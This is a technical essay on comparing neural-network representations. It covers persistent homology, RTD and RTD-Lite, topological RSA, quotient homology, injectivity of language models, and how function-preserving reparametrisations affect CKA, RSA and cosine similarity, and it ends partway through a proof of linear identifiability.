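A finite set of activation vectors has no loops or cavities, because topologically it is a set of separate points. To estimate the shape the points come from, researchers must decide which points to connect, and nearly all methods decide this by distance. These methods can therefore indicate a change in topology when only the distances have changed. This problem affects both scores that compare the topology of two layers and a well-known finding that networks simplify the topology of their data from layer to layer.

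### How persistent homology finds a loop

Persistent homology tries every distance instead of choosing one. The usual version has three steps:

1. Join every two points whose distance is at most a threshold ε, which starts at 0.
2. Fill in a triangle wherever three points are all joined to one another, a solid tetrahedron wherever four are, and so on. The result is the Vietoris–Rips complex.
3. Raise ε, and record the value at which each piece or hole appears and the value at which it disappears. A piece disappears when it merges with another, and a hole when triangles or larger blocks fill it.

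Each piece or hole has a bar that runs from its appearance to its disappearance, and the list of bars is called the barcode. Researchers usually treat long bars as features of the underlying shape and short ones as noise.

The corners of a square of side 2 are four separate pieces at ε = 0. At ε = 2 all four sides appear, joining the corners into one piece with one loop. The diagonals appear at ε = 2√2 (about 2.83), and the triangles they complete fill the square, so the loop's bar runs from 2 to 2√2.

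Shrinking one axis to a tenth of its length is a homeomorphism. It shortens two sides to 0.2, leaves the other two at 2, and makes the diagonals √4.04, or about 2.01. The loop now appears at 2 and closes at about 2.01. Someone who ignored bars shorter than 0.1 would count one loop before the change and none after it.

If the four points came from a ring, the squashed ring still has one loop, so its true Betti numbers have not changed. But it is only about 0.2 wide, and a sample would need gaps of less than 0.2 between neighbouring points to show the loop. A homeomorphism can make the required sample arbitrarily large. For any fixed sample of n distinct points in two or more dimensions, a homeomorphism can move them to any other n distinct points, and so turn any barcode of n points into any other.

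Beshkov (2025), in *A Quotient Homology Theory of Representation in Neural Networks*, cites earlier studies in which persistent homology responded to curvature and convexity, which are not topological properties. Beshkov also warns that persistent homology is sensitive to outliers, sparse sampling and strongly non-linear maps, and such maps are common in neural networks.

### Stability is not invariance

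Persistent homology does have a guarantee against small errors, which Cohen-Steiner and colleagues proved. Paluzo-Hidalgo (2025), in *Latent Space Topology Evolution in Multilayer Perceptrons*, gives it in this form:

d_B(Dgm(f), Dgm(g)) ≤ ‖f − g‖_∞

For a set of points, f assigns to each edge, triangle or larger block the threshold at which it appears, which is the largest distance between any two of its corners. g does the same after the points have moved. Dgm(f) is the persistence diagram of f, which plots each bar as a point whose coordinates are the bar's start and end. The right-hand side is the largest change in any threshold.

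The left-hand side is the bottleneck distance. Each way of pairing the bars of one diagram with those of the other has a largest mismatch between endpoints, and the bottleneck distance is the smallest such value over all pairings. A bar may stay unpaired, in which case its mismatch is half its length.

If no distance between points changes by more than ε, the endpoints of the bars move by at most ε, and only bars of length at most 2ε can appear or vanish. For instance, moving every activation vector by at most 0.01 changes each distance by at most 0.02, so a loop whose bar is longer than 0.04 must survive.

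The theorem limits how much measurement noise can change the barcode, but it sets no such limit for homeomorphisms, which can change distances by any amount. Shrinking the square changed one of the distances by 1.8, so the theorem did not guarantee that the loop, whose bar was 0.83 long, would survive.

### Representation Topology Divergence

A barcode also doesn't record which input is at which position. The twist that swapped two corners of the square leaves the same four positions occupied, so the barcode doesn't change. Scrambling the cube doesn't change its barcode either. Comparing two layers by their separate barcodes therefore loses the information about which rows correspond to the same input.

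Barannikov, Trofimov and colleagues (2022), in *Representation Topology Divergence*, restored the pairing. Their score, RTD, works as follows:

1. Compute all distances between inputs in X, and all distances between the same inputs in Y. Divide each set by its 90th percentile.
2. At each threshold ε, build one graph that joins inputs at most ε apart in X, and a combined graph that joins inputs at most ε apart in X or in Y.
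3. Find the clusters that are separate in X's graph but already merged in the combined graph, and the loops in the combined graph that do not come from X. Add up the lengths of their bars.
4. Swap X and Y, repeat, and average the two totals.

By default, RTD is computed on 500 randomly chosen inputs and averaged over ten such draws. A score of 0 means that the method detected no difference. RTD uses only the distances between points, so it is invariant to rotations, reflections and shifts. Dividing the distances by the percentile also makes it invariant to uniform scaling. It is not invariant to invertible linear maps in general, so it has the same invariances as linear CKA.

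The two measures still respond to quite different things, as the small examples show. The last column is for a simplified version of RTD, described below.

| Change to the activations | Linear CKA (identical: 1) | RTD (identical: 0) | RTD-Lite (identical: 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square, one axis shrunk to a tenth | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Square, two corners swapped by the twist | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Cube, corners scrambled | 0 | 0 | 0 |

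After the twist, every pair of inputs is one side length apart in at least one of the two layers. The combined graph therefore joins every pair at the threshold where X's own graph becomes connected, so there are no clusters to report and no extra loops. X has a loop that is already filled in in the combined graph, but RTD records this one dimension higher, which the default score leaves out. The same happens with the cube. By contrast, shrinking an axis brings two pairs of inputs close together in only one layer, and RTD counts the whole range of thresholds at which they have merged in that layer but not in the other.

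Both shapes are unusually regular. In a large, irregular sample, scrambling the inputs would normally change which clusters merge and at what scale, and RTD would detect the change. But the examples show that a low RTD does not prove that two layers arrange their inputs alike.

### What RTD gains over CKA

Barannikov and colleagues tested the score on artificial points in the plane. In one test they split a cloud of 300 points into 2 to 12 clusters and moved the clusters onto a circle of radius 10. In the other they spread 500 points over one to five concentric rings. They used Kendall's rank correlation to check whether each measure changed steadily with the number of clusters or rings.

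| Measure | Clusters | Rings |
|---|---|---|
| RTD | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Linear CKA | 0.23 | −0.2 |
| SVCCA | 0.14 | −0.2 |

RTD clearly does best on this test, although a homeomorphism of the plane could map the 300 points of the single cloud to any of the split versions. The test measures sensitivity to clustering at some visible scale, and a measure exactly invariant under homeomorphisms would have failed it.

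The results on trained networks are harder to interpret. Barannikov and colleagues altered the input images more and more strongly, and measured how far the activations of an image classifier moved from the original ones. They compared this with disagreement, the share of images on which the predicted class changed, divided by the average error rate. They also compared it with the error rate itself. These are the correlations for four of the eight kinds of alteration:

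| Alteration | Disagreement, RTD | Disagreement, 1 − CKA | Error rate, RTD | Error rate, 1 − CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.968 | 0.928 | 0.984 | 0.967 |
| Blur | 0.982 | 0.915 | 0.974 | 0.999 |
| Loss of colour | 0.998 | 0.937 | 0.875 | 0.978 |
| Rotation | 0.962 | 0.861 | 0.945 | 0.984 |

RTD tracked disagreement better than CKA for all eight alterations, but CKA tracked the error rate better for seven of them, so the choice of measure depends on whether disagreement or error rate matters more. All the correlations are high partly because both measures, disagreement and the error rate grow with the strength of the alteration, and any measure that rises steadily with that strength will correlate highly.

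A comparison of ensembles avoids this problem. Disagreement between predictions was 34% lower among networks saved during a single training run than among networks trained from separate starting points. RTD was 32% lower, and 1 − CKA was 65% lower. On this evidence, RTD's scale is closer to that of the differences in predictions, but the comparison used only one architecture and four networks of each kind.

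The main drawback is speed. Finding the bars can take time proportional to the cube of the number of triangles and other blocks, and that number grows very quickly with the number of inputs.

### A faster version that only counts clusters

Tulchinskii, Voronkova and colleagues (2025), in *RTD-Lite*, kept the clusters and dropped the loops. This reduces the calculation to minimum spanning trees. A minimum spanning tree is the set of joins with the smallest total length that connects all the points. If T(X) is the total length for X and T(X, Y) is the total for the combined graph, in which each pair has the smaller of its two distances, the one-way score is

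T(X) − T(X, Y)

For the square, the three joins have a total normalised length of 2.121. In the combined graph with the shrunken square, the total is only 0.906, so the score is 1.215. The score in the other direction is 1.194 − 0.906 = 0.288, and the average of the two is 0.75. Full RTD is 0.90 because it also counts a loop that the combined graph forms too early.

Running time grows with the square of the number of inputs. On 50,000 images, RTD-Lite took 3.75 minutes and CKA took 36, while full RTD ran out of memory.

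Tulchinskii and colleagues also ran the layer-matching test on convolutional networks trained with ten different seeds. They used each measure to try to match a layer of one network to the corresponding layer of another.

| Measure | Layers matched correctly |
|---|---|
| RTD | 98% |
| RTD-Lite | 98% |
| CKA | 96% |

A gap of two percentage points is too small to show that the topological measure is better. Kornblith and colleagues got 99.3% with linear CKA in a very similar test, so set-up details matter more than the choice between these measures.

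Leaving out loops can reverse a result. In the cluster test, full RTD rose with the number of clusters, but RTD-Lite, which tracks only merging, fell. Two clusters on opposite sides of the circle are 20 apart, whereas neighbours among twelve are only about 5 apart and merge sooner, so by RTD-Lite the twelve clusters are closer to the original single cloud.

### Topological RSA

Lin and Kriegeskorte instead changed only the distances in RSA. In their experiments, they replaced the distances in each representation with ranks, then set the lower and upper thresholds, l and u, of the transform described above as percentiles. Any map that preserves the order of the distances therefore leaves the result unchanged, as with ordinary RSA based on Spearman's correlation.

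The method compares labelled pairs of inputs rather than counting holes, so it detects the twist. If the thresholds set the sides of the square to 0 and the diagonals to 1, the correlation between the two lists is −0.5, the same as for ordinary RSA.

A second version replaces these distances with the length of the shortest path through the graph of near neighbours. Lin and Kriegeskorte illustrate it with 40 points along a figure of eight whose strands either cross in the middle or just miss each other. Ordinary distances barely differ between the two cases, but a crossing creates a shortcut that changes the path lengths between many pairs. The drawback is that a path's length depends on which other inputs are in the sample.

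They tested the method on brain scans of 24 people who looked at 62 images. The task was to identify which of eight visual regions a set of measurements came from by comparing it with the same regions in the other people. The best thresholds were the 40th and 65th percentiles, but many others did about as well, including settings close to ordinary RSA. Settings that emphasised topology and settings that emphasised geometry did not differ significantly (p = 0.43). Settings that only registered whether two images were very close neighbours did worse than either (p = 0.005 for both).

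The test for artificial networks was to identify layers across ten copies of an image classifier trained from different seeds. Topological and geometric settings again performed similarly when there was little noise, but the geometric settings did better with more noise added to the distances. This is evidence against the idea that topology is the more robust description, at least for this kind of noise.

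Lin and Kriegeskorte conclude that topological RSA performs as well as ordinary RSA, but no better. They show that roughly the smallest third and the largest third of the distances can lose their detail without making brain regions harder to identify. Topological RSA also lets researchers test topological hypotheses. For example, the visual cortex's responses to stripes at all orientations should form a circle. The circle may well be uneven, because the brain represents vertical and horizontal stripes more precisely. Ordinary RSA would need a prediction of exactly how uneven it is.

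### When a layer preserves topology

Examining a network's weights can sometimes establish whether a layer preserves topology, which a finite sample of activations cannot do. If a layer is a homeomorphism onto its image, it preserves every topological property of its input, even if the barcode computed from the sample changes.

A tanh layer with an invertible weight matrix meets this condition. So does a layer that is wider than its input, provided the rank of its weight matrix equals the number of input neurons. A narrower layer cannot be one-to-one on the whole space, although it may be on the part that the activations occupy. In practice, rounding can also give different inputs the same output. In 32-bit arithmetic, tanh(10) and tanh(20) both round to exactly 1.

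Shahidullah (2022), in *Topological Data Analysis of Neural Network Layer Representations*, trained small networks with hidden layers of 10, 30 and 10 neurons to recognise points on a twisted torus in four dimensions. The torus appeared to deform continuously through the first two layers of the tanh network, but only through the first layer of a ReLU network. This fits the theory, since the first two layers widen and the third narrows. Shahidullah calls the experiment preliminary, and the barcodes were noisy.

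Residual layers, which most modern networks use, add an update to their input: x → x + g(x). Suppose the update changes slowly, so that ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖ ≤ L‖x − x′‖ for some L below 1. Then

(1 − L)‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖(x + g(x)) − (x′ + g(x′))‖ ≤ (1 + L)‖x − x′‖

The left-hand inequality means that different inputs have different outputs, and that nearby outputs come from nearby inputs. Every vector y is also the output of some x, which can be found by repeatedly replacing x with y − g(x), because each step multiplies the error by at most L. So the layer is a homeomorphism of the whole space, with a distortion of at most (1 + L)/(1 − L), which is 3 for L = 0.5.

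The argument depends on the size of g's slope, not on whether g contains ReLUs. The layer x → x − 2 tanh(x), whose update has a slope of −2 at zero, sends both 0 and about 1.915 to 0. Ordinary training does not constrain L to stay below 1, so a residual connection alone does not guarantee that a layer is invertible. In a transformer, attention makes the update at one token depend on the activations at other tokens, so the argument applies to the activations of the whole text taken together, not to each token's vector separately.

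### ReLU layers and the rank decomposition

ReLU maps all negative numbers to 0, but a layer of ReLUs may still give each input a different output. If one neuron computes ReLU(x) and another computes ReLU(−x), then 3 becomes (3, 0) and −2 becomes (0, 2), and no two numbers share an output.

Beshkov and Einevoll (2024), in *A rank decomposition for the topological classification of neural representations*, worked out when merging happens. A ReLU network divides its input space into regions. Within each region the same neurons are active, so the network is an affine map, x → xA + b. This map is one-to-one on the region if the rank of A equals the input dimension m. If the rank is lower, the map flattens the region, and any part of the data that needs all m dimensions will lose its topology.

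Since inactive neurons contribute nothing, a layer needs at least m active neurons to have rank m. Beshkov and Einevoll make a rough estimate by treating every pattern of active and inactive neurons as equally likely. The share of patterns with too few active neurons in a layer of width n is then

(1/2ⁿ) · Σ C(n, k), summed over k from 0 to m − 1

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k neurons out of n. For ten-dimensional inputs, this is 99.9% at width 10, 41% at width 20 and about three in a million at width 50.

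Their simulations of random one-layer networks showed the same tendency. As the width grew, the lowest rank at any of 1,000 sampled points rose until it reached the input dimension. But width alone is not enough, because a layer of any width maps every input with positive coordinates to zero if all its weights are negative and it has no biases.

Training can raise or lower the rank. In a network that learned to classify handwritten digits with over 98.4% accuracy, the rank around the test images started at about half the layer width and fell to nearly 7, the lower end of an estimated range of 7 to 13 for the dimension of the digit images. The rank fell less around random noise inputs.

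Beshkov and Einevoll also trained networks to compute the sum of the squares of 20 numbers, either exactly or rounded to a few levels. With two or three levels, which makes the task a kind of classification, fewer neurons were active after training than before. With the exact sum, more were active. This makes sense because a classifier can merge inputs of the same class and still be correct, while merging is more likely to cause errors in a network that must track a continuous quantity. The number of active neurons is only an upper limit on the rank, though, so this evidence is indirect.

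Full rank does not rule out merging either. The network ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) = |x| has full rank on both sides of zero, but it sends both 2 and −2 to 2 because the images of the two regions overlap.

### Falling Betti numbers

The best-known study of topology across layers relied on distances. In *Topology of deep neural networks*, Naitzat, Zhitnikov and Lim (2020) trained networks to near-perfect accuracy on artificial data with known topology and estimated Betti numbers at each layer. One data set had a class of nine separate discs inside a larger disc, another had nine pairs of linked rings, and the third had nine pairs of concentric spheres. In the class that Beshkov later re-examined, the Betti numbers at the input were (9, 0, 0) for the discs, (9, 9, 0) for the rings and (9, 0, 9) for the spheres.

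These numbers fell through the layers, mostly in the early ones. The survey *Topological Data Analysis for Neural Network Analysis* (2023) also reports that narrow layers simplified the data faster than wide ones, and that networks whose layers shrank towards the output seemed to force larger changes. Real data sets showed a similar loss of features.

A fall from nine pieces to one would mean that the layer's activations are not a homeomorphic image of the input. But Naitzat and colleagues had to estimate these counts from samples. They joined each point to its nearest neighbours, measured distances along the resulting graph, and counted pieces and holes at one fixed scale. If a layer moves two discs very close together, this method may count them as one piece even though no two inputs have the same activations.

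### Finding merged inputs from the weights

Beshkov's quotient homology does not use distances between activations. It works because a ReLU network on a compact set of inputs can change the topology only by mapping different inputs to the same point. One can therefore find which inputs the network maps together, glue them together in the input data, and count the holes in the result.

Beshkov finds the glued inputs by taking a data point in one region and checking whether any point in another region has exactly the same output. Since the network is affine on both regions, this is a linear programming problem. He proves that gluing these points gives the right Betti numbers if the data set's intersection with every region is convex. Flattened regions then cause no errors, because a convex set has no holes before or after flattening.

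One of his examples is a network that maps an interval to a curve whose two ends nearly touch. Persistent homology on the output finds a loop, but quotient homology correctly finds none, since the ends never meet.

Quotient homology is invariant because applying a homeomorphism to the activations does not change which inputs share an activation vector, so the same inputs stay glued together. The earlier proof showed that an invariant measure on activation matrices is constant when the rows are distinct. Quotient homology avoids this limit because it also uses the weights, which determine which points would coincide among inputs that nobody sampled.

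Beshkov repeated the experiments of Naitzat and colleagues with 7,500 to 8,000 points per data set. He obtained the same rapid fall in Betti numbers with their method, but with quotient homology the fall was much more gradual for all three data sets. The early layers seem to twist and squeeze the data so that pieces and holes become hard to detect at the chosen scale, while the actual merging happens later.

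In another experiment, he trained networks to separate concentric spheres into two classes. In the network he shows layer by layer, no sampled inputs merged until the last layer, where 25 neurons feed into two outputs.

These results weaken the evidence that early layers simplify topology, but they have limits. Beshkov only examines regions that contain at least one data point, so he can miss a merger with an unsampled region. He can also count a merger with a point that lies in the right region but is not a possible input. To save time, he skips pairs that are far apart. The calculation is feasible only for small networks with few input dimensions, so nobody knows whether large models behave the same way.

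It is also unclear how much the difference matters for performance. A linear classifier needs the classes to be separable, but each class can have any number of pieces. Still, classifiers trained for a long time tend to collapse each class towards a single point, which simplifies the classes more than the task requires.

Paluzo-Hidalgo tracks individual features across layers instead of comparing totals. He covers each layer's activations with overlapping patches and builds a complex from the overlaps. Maps between the complexes of successive layers then show which pieces and loops survive and which merge. The result depends on the choice of patches, but he proves that small changes to them have only small effects.

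### Language models keep prompts apart

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves a stronger result about merging in language models. With probability one over the random starting weights, a standard transformer gives any two different prompts different activation vectors at the last token. The theorem assumes a finite vocabulary, a limit on prompt length, a class of smooth activation functions that excludes ReLU, and a finite number of gradient descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1.

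The proof goes like this:

1. For two prompts, treat the squared distance between their activation vectors as a function of the network's weights. Every component of the network is analytic, meaning that a power series describes it near each point, so this function is analytic too.
2. An analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of volume zero.
3. It is not zero everywhere, because some weights separate the prompts. For example, an attention head can copy the first token at which they differ to the last position.
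4. Random starting weights therefore have probability zero of making the two prompts collide. A gradient descent step cannot squeeze a set of positive volume into one of volume zero, except on a negligible set of weights, so the probability remains zero after training.
5. There are only finitely many pairs of prompts, so with probability one none of them collide.

Nikolaou and colleagues also ran billions of comparisons on six language models and found no collisions. The smallest distances were far above their cut-off of 10⁻⁶, and in the smallest GPT-2 model they grew with depth. Given a layer's activations at every position, their algorithm recovers the exact prompt one token at a time, trying candidates at each position until the activation matches. Someone could still create collisions deliberately, for instance by giving two tokens the same starting vector or by rounding the activations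 coarsely.

*Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) points out that language models are not strictly invertible. A common form of normalisation subtracts the average over neurons, so it gives the same output for v and v + (1, …, 1), and for many other sets of vectors. But real prompts produce only a finite number of vectors, and normalisation almost surely gives different outputs for different vectors in that set.

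### Why being one-to-one is not enough

A continuous one-to-one map can have a discontinuous inverse, as in the earlier example of an interval wrapped once around a circle. That interval is not compact because it lacks one endpoint.

A continuous one-to-one map on a compact set of inputs has a continuous inverse. To see why, suppose the activations of inputs x₁, x₂, … approach the activation of an input x. By compactness, a subsequence of the xᵢ approaches a limit x′ in the set. By continuity, x′ has the same activation as x, and since the map is one-to-one, x′ = x. The same reasoning applies to every subsequence, so the whole sequence approaches x. Beshkov uses this fact to show that a ReLU network on a compact manifold is a homeomorphism onto its image exactly when it merges no two points.

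In a finite set of prompts, each prompt is an isolated point, so continuity is trivial in both directions. The theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues therefore makes the map from prompts to activations a homeomorphism, but the same is true of any map that assigns different vectors to different prompts, even at random. This does not imply that similar prompts have similar activations.

Even this could fail if prompts can be arbitrarily long. If the activations stay within a bounded region, infinitely many distinct ones must accumulate somewhere. If they accumulate at the activation vector of some prompt, the inverse would be discontinuous there.

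The theorem also means that different prompts almost surely have different final-token activations. A measure invariant under homeomorphisms therefore cannot distinguish models by which prompts share an activation vector, and it would give a trained language model and an untrained one exactly the same score.

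## Which changes of coordinates leave a network's function unchanged

A measure invariant under every homeomorphism ignores too much, so comparing networks requires a smaller set of invariances. Adjusting later weights can undo some changes to a layer's activations, so that every input still produces the same output. These changes are called function-preserving reparametrisations. A popular argument is that they should not affect the similarity score, because they don't affect what the network computes, and that every other change should affect it.

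The argument rests on three premises, each of which needs qualification: the network determines a definite set of coordinate changes, separately trained networks differ by changes in that set, and only the outputs matter.

### What the surrounding weights can undo

As Cain's example showed, a linear readout can compensate for any invertible linear map of the activations. If the activations h become hA, replacing the weights W with A⁻¹W restores the output hW. If the readout has a constant term, it can also compensate for a shift.

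The earlier layers must also be able to produce the new activations, and this is often the tighter restriction. A ReLU layer never outputs a negative number, so it generally can't produce a rotated version of its old activations. But we can reorder its neurons. We can also triple a neuron's activation by tripling its incoming weights and bias, then divide its outgoing weights by 3 to keep the network's output the same. A tanh neuron can't be rescaled this way, but we can flip the sign of its activation, because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z).

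Each layer of a transformer applies weight matrices to a normalised copy of a shared vector, called the residual stream, and adds its result to that vector. One common normalisation, RMSNorm, divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries. A rotation R leaves the root mean square unchanged, so RMSNorm(xR) = RMSNorm(x)R, and the surrounding matrices can absorb R. A stretch along one axis would change the root mean square by different factors for different inputs, which no fixed matrix can correct.

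Karasan (2026), in *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations*, describes the groups of coordinate changes that result. With RMSNorm, any orthogonal map preserves the function once each neuron's gain has been merged into the neighbouring matrices. LayerNorm first subtracts the mean over neurons, so the orthogonal map must also leave the vector (1, …, 1) fixed. With two neurons, this allows only the identity and a swap, but with thousands the map can still act freely on all but one dimension. Methods for compressing language models, such as QuaRot, already rotate the residual stream in this way.

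| Activations | Changes that the weights can absorb |
|---|---|
| Input to a linear readout, if the earlier layers can produce any linear map of it | invertible linear maps |
| Residual stream with RMSNorm | orthogonal maps |
| Residual stream with LayerNorm | orthogonal maps that fix (1, …, 1) |
| ReLU layer | permutations, positive rescaling of each neuron |
| tanh layer | permutations, sign flips |

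The changes of coordinates that leave the function unchanged therefore depend on the type of layer, and the standard measures match them poorly. CKA is unchanged by rotations, which suits a residual stream with RMSNorm. But tripling one neuron's activations in the four-point square lowered CKA to 0.78, and in a ReLU layer that change can leave the function unchanged. CCA is unaffected by the tripling, but it is also unaffected by rotations, which do not preserve the function in a ReLU layer. A measure suited to a ReLU layer would divide each neuron's activations by their size, then look for the best renumbering of the neurons.

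### Why the next layer cannot undo a general homeomorphism

If a homeomorphism f changes the activations, the next layer would have to apply f⁻¹ before its own computation to keep the network's function unchanged. If f cubes each activation, for example, the layer would have to take cube roots, which matrix multiplication can't do.

If the readout W keeps all the information in the activations, no new readout matrix can compensate for a non-linear f. Suppose some matrix W′ did restore the output, so that f(h)W′ = hW for every h. Because W keeps all the information, another matrix can recover h from hW, which equals f(h)W′. Then h is a linear function of f(h), so f must be linear too. If f cubes each activation, extra layers could approximate the cube roots, but the network would then have a different architecture.

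Most readouts do lose information, however. If an image classifier has 512 neurons in its last hidden layer and ten classes, its output does not depend on at least 502 dimensions of that layer. Any change confined to those dimensions, even a non-linear one, leaves the output the same. For instance, if the output depends only on u, the shear (u, v) → (u, v + u²) has no effect on it. The harmless changes therefore include some non-linear homeomorphisms, and W determines which ones. A measure computed only from the activation matrices X and Y does not use W, so it cannot be invariant to exactly the harmless changes.

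### Cosine similarity and nearest neighbours

Cain measured how much a compensated linear map changes common descriptions of activations. One such description is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two activation vectors. The vectors (1, 0) and (1, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0.71. If the first neuron's activations triple, the vectors become (3, 0) and (3, 1), and their similarity rises to 0.95.

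Cain applied compensated maps to the hidden activations of two small trained classifiers. Every prediction stayed the same, and the outputs differed only by rounding errors of about 0.00001. Cain then compared the cosine similarities between pairs of inputs, and each input's ten nearest neighbours, before and after the change. The overlap in the table is the number of shared neighbours divided by the number that appear in either list.

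| Network | Mean change in cosine similarity | Overlap of neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.13 | 0.72 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.05 | 0.72 |
| CIFAR-10, map with distortion 20 | 0.08 | 0.63 |

An overlap of 0.72 means that about 8.4 of the ten neighbours were shared, and 0.63 means about 7.7. The map with distortion 20 changed the nearest neighbour for about 37% of the inputs. The map with distortion 1 was orthogonal and left the cosine similarities unchanged.

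The outputs are identical by construction, so the experiment shows that a network's function does not determine its cosine similarities. It does not measure how much the cosine similarities of two trained networks differ for this reason, because Cain chose the matrices instead of taking them from training.

Cain suggests whitening the activations first, which reduces any invertible linear map to a rotation and so makes the cosine similarities agree. But whitening also equalises the variances, which ranged from about 0.015 to 36.6 in the digits network. If the lowest-variance directions are mostly noise, whitening amplifies that noise, as CCA does.

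### A rotation that changes a decision

Karasan's experiments use language models and only the rotations that their architectures can absorb into their weights, so the altered model has the same architecture with different weights. The experiments study parallel analysis, a method for deciding how many principal components stand out from noise. The method shuffles each neuron's activations separately, which breaks up the correlations between neurons, and keeps the leading components whose variance exceeds what nearly all such shuffles produce.

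The number of components the method keeps depends on the axes. Suppose all the activation vectors lie on one line. If the line runs along the first neuron's axis, only one column varies. Shuffling a single column doesn't change its variance, so the method keeps no components. If a rotation spreads the same line over three neurons, shuffling breaks up their correlation, and the method keeps one component. Karasan proves this for a rotation compatible even with LayerNorm. At the usual 95% threshold, 40 inputs are enough.

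The study covered five language models with about 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters, three question-answering data sets and five orthogonal maps per model. It used parallel analysis in a score for deciding whether a passage contains the evidence needed to answer a question.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Orthogonal map, number of components | changed for 79% of passages (median) |
| Orthogonal map, decision about the passage | changed for 26% (median) |
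| New random shuffles without an orthogonal map, decision | changed for 0 of 1,200 |
| Orthogonal map, activations centred but not rescaled, number of components | changed for 1,141 of 1,200 |

The number of components changed by a median of only 2 from about 39, but this was enough to reverse many decisions. In the last test, the orthogonal map preserves the variances of the real components exactly, so the change must come from the shuffled data.

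Karasan also tried two scores built from dot products between activation vectors, which orthogonal maps leave unchanged. They distinguished the two kinds of passage about as well, ranking a passage with the evidence above one without it about 70% of the time, so sensitivity to the axes brought no benefit here. The models were small and the orthogonal maps were of a special type, so the 26% may not carry over to other settings.

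### Identical functions with unrelated similarity tables

CKA and RSA, which are invariant to rotations, can also change when the function does not. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, studied networks with one hidden layer. They show that a broad class of function-preserving changes acts on the activations through just three operations and their inverses:

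- Scaling multiplies a neuron's activations, and the outgoing weights compensate.
- Duplication replaces a neuron with several copies that share its outgoing weight.
- Addition introduces new neurons whose effects on the output are zero or cancel out.

The similarity table XXᵀ is a sum with one term per neuron. Scaling or duplicating a neuron changes the weight of its term, and adding a neuron adds a new term, so all three operations can change the table.

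One of the exclusive-or networks that Theiss and colleagues analyse has two hidden neurons. Up to a common factor, they compute n₁ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁) and n₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁ + 2), and the network's output is 2n₁ − n₂ + 1. The output is positive when the inputs x₁ and x₂ have different signs. We can add a third neuron, n₃ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + 2), with an outgoing weight of 0.

| Input | n₁ | n₂ | Output | n₃ |
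|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, −1) | 0 | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| (1, −1) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| (−1, 1) | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 2 | −1 | 4 |

If we also triple n₃, the function does not change. But the dot products between different inputs now have a correlation of only 0.08 with the original network's dot products. Their correlation with the dot products of a different exclusive-or network, which contains a neuron like n₃, rises from −0.03 to 0.99.

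This change is not a homeomorphism of the activations. The inputs (−1, −1) and (1, 1) produce the same activation vector, (0, 2), in the original network, but n₃ takes different values on them. The value of a measure invariant under all homeomorphisms could therefore still change, even though the measure would ignore almost everything else. Invariance under homeomorphisms is both too broad and too narrow for ignoring function-preserving changes.

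Theiss and colleagues prove that the range of possible correlations with a fixed reference table grows with the number of neurons until it reaches a limit. For ReLU networks, this limit does not depend on the network's function. If the number of test inputs is at most one more than the number of input dimensions (up to 3,073 images for colour images of 32 by 32 pixels), the correlation can typically be made arbitrarily close to 1 or −1. The reference table could come from brain recordings, so neurons that don't affect the output could, in principle, account for a network's resemblance to a brain.

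Reaching these extremes may take a very wide layer. For 100 test inputs, 4,949 more neurons than the function requires are certain to be enough. The theorem also covers only which weights exist, not which ones training finds.

Preferring small weights can make the answer unique again. Suppose a neuron's incoming weights have length a and its outgoing weights have length b. Multiplying the incoming weights by c and dividing the outgoing weights by c changes the sum of their squares to c²a² + b²/c², which is smallest when the two terms are equal. This fixes the scale of every neuron. Neurons that contribute nothing, such as n₃, only add to the total, so the minimum excludes them. Each remaining feature's weight in the similarity table then matches its contribution to the output.

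For ReLU networks, Theiss and colleagues prove that the table with the smallest total is unique if the hidden layer is wide enough and the features' contributions to the output are linearly independent. All six types of exclusive-or network they found by training satisfy these conditions. Weight decay, a common penalty on squared weights, pushes training toward this table, but a real network may stop well short of it. Theiss and colleagues don't claim to have listed every function-preserving change, and deeper networks may have others.

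### Symmetries in the inputs

*Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) describes a source of differences that doesn't require idle neurons. Its simplest example encodes an angle with four ReLU neurons whose preferred angles are 90 degrees apart. Each neuron's activation is the cosine of the difference between the input angle and its preferred angle, or 0 if that cosine is negative. The code depends only on the spacing of the preferred angles, so we can shift all four by the same offset φ.

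Subtracting the activations of opposite neurons gives the input's two coordinates, rotated by φ. A linear readout can rotate them back, so it recovers the input exactly at every offset. But the dot product between the activation vectors for two inputs 90 degrees apart is sin φ · cos φ, which rises from 0 at an offset of 0 to 0.5 at 45 degrees. The dot product of each vector with itself is always 1.

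Each version of the code maps the circle of angles continuously and one-to-one into the activation space, so the activations for any two offsets are homeomorphic. In general, no linear map relates them, because the ReLUs switch on and off at different angles. A linear readout can still be adjusted to the change, because it has to recover only two numbers from the four neurons.

The effect shrinks quickly as neurons are added. If each neuron still responds to half of the circle, the similarity varies by up to 0.5 with four neurons but by only about 0.025 with 16. However, the effect came back in some training runs with 15 neurons, where either all the neurons collapsed onto four directions or all but four became inactive.

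Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth also trained 1,000 networks to reproduce one handwritten character at 180 different rotations. Among those with 15 active neurons, CKA fell as the difference in offset between two networks grew (correlation −0.91). The reconstruction error was nearly uncorrelated with the offset (0.03).

The equivalence holds only for tasks that treat all rotations alike. If upright characters have a special meaning, the offset may affect performance, and a measure should be able to detect it. A measure that ignored offsets only when they are harmless would need information about the symmetry of the inputs, which the activation matrices don't contain.

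### When equal outputs imply a linear map

The changes described so far are ones that somebody could make to a network. A separate question is whether separately trained networks differ by such changes. Roeder and colleagues' 2021 linear identifiability theorem partly answers this question for the last layer.

The theorem covers language models and many classifiers. They turn an input x into an activation vector f(x), give each label or token y a vector g(y), and make the probability of y proportional to exp(f(x) · g(y)). Suppose a second model with vectors f′ and g′ gives the same probability to every label for every input. The proof is short:

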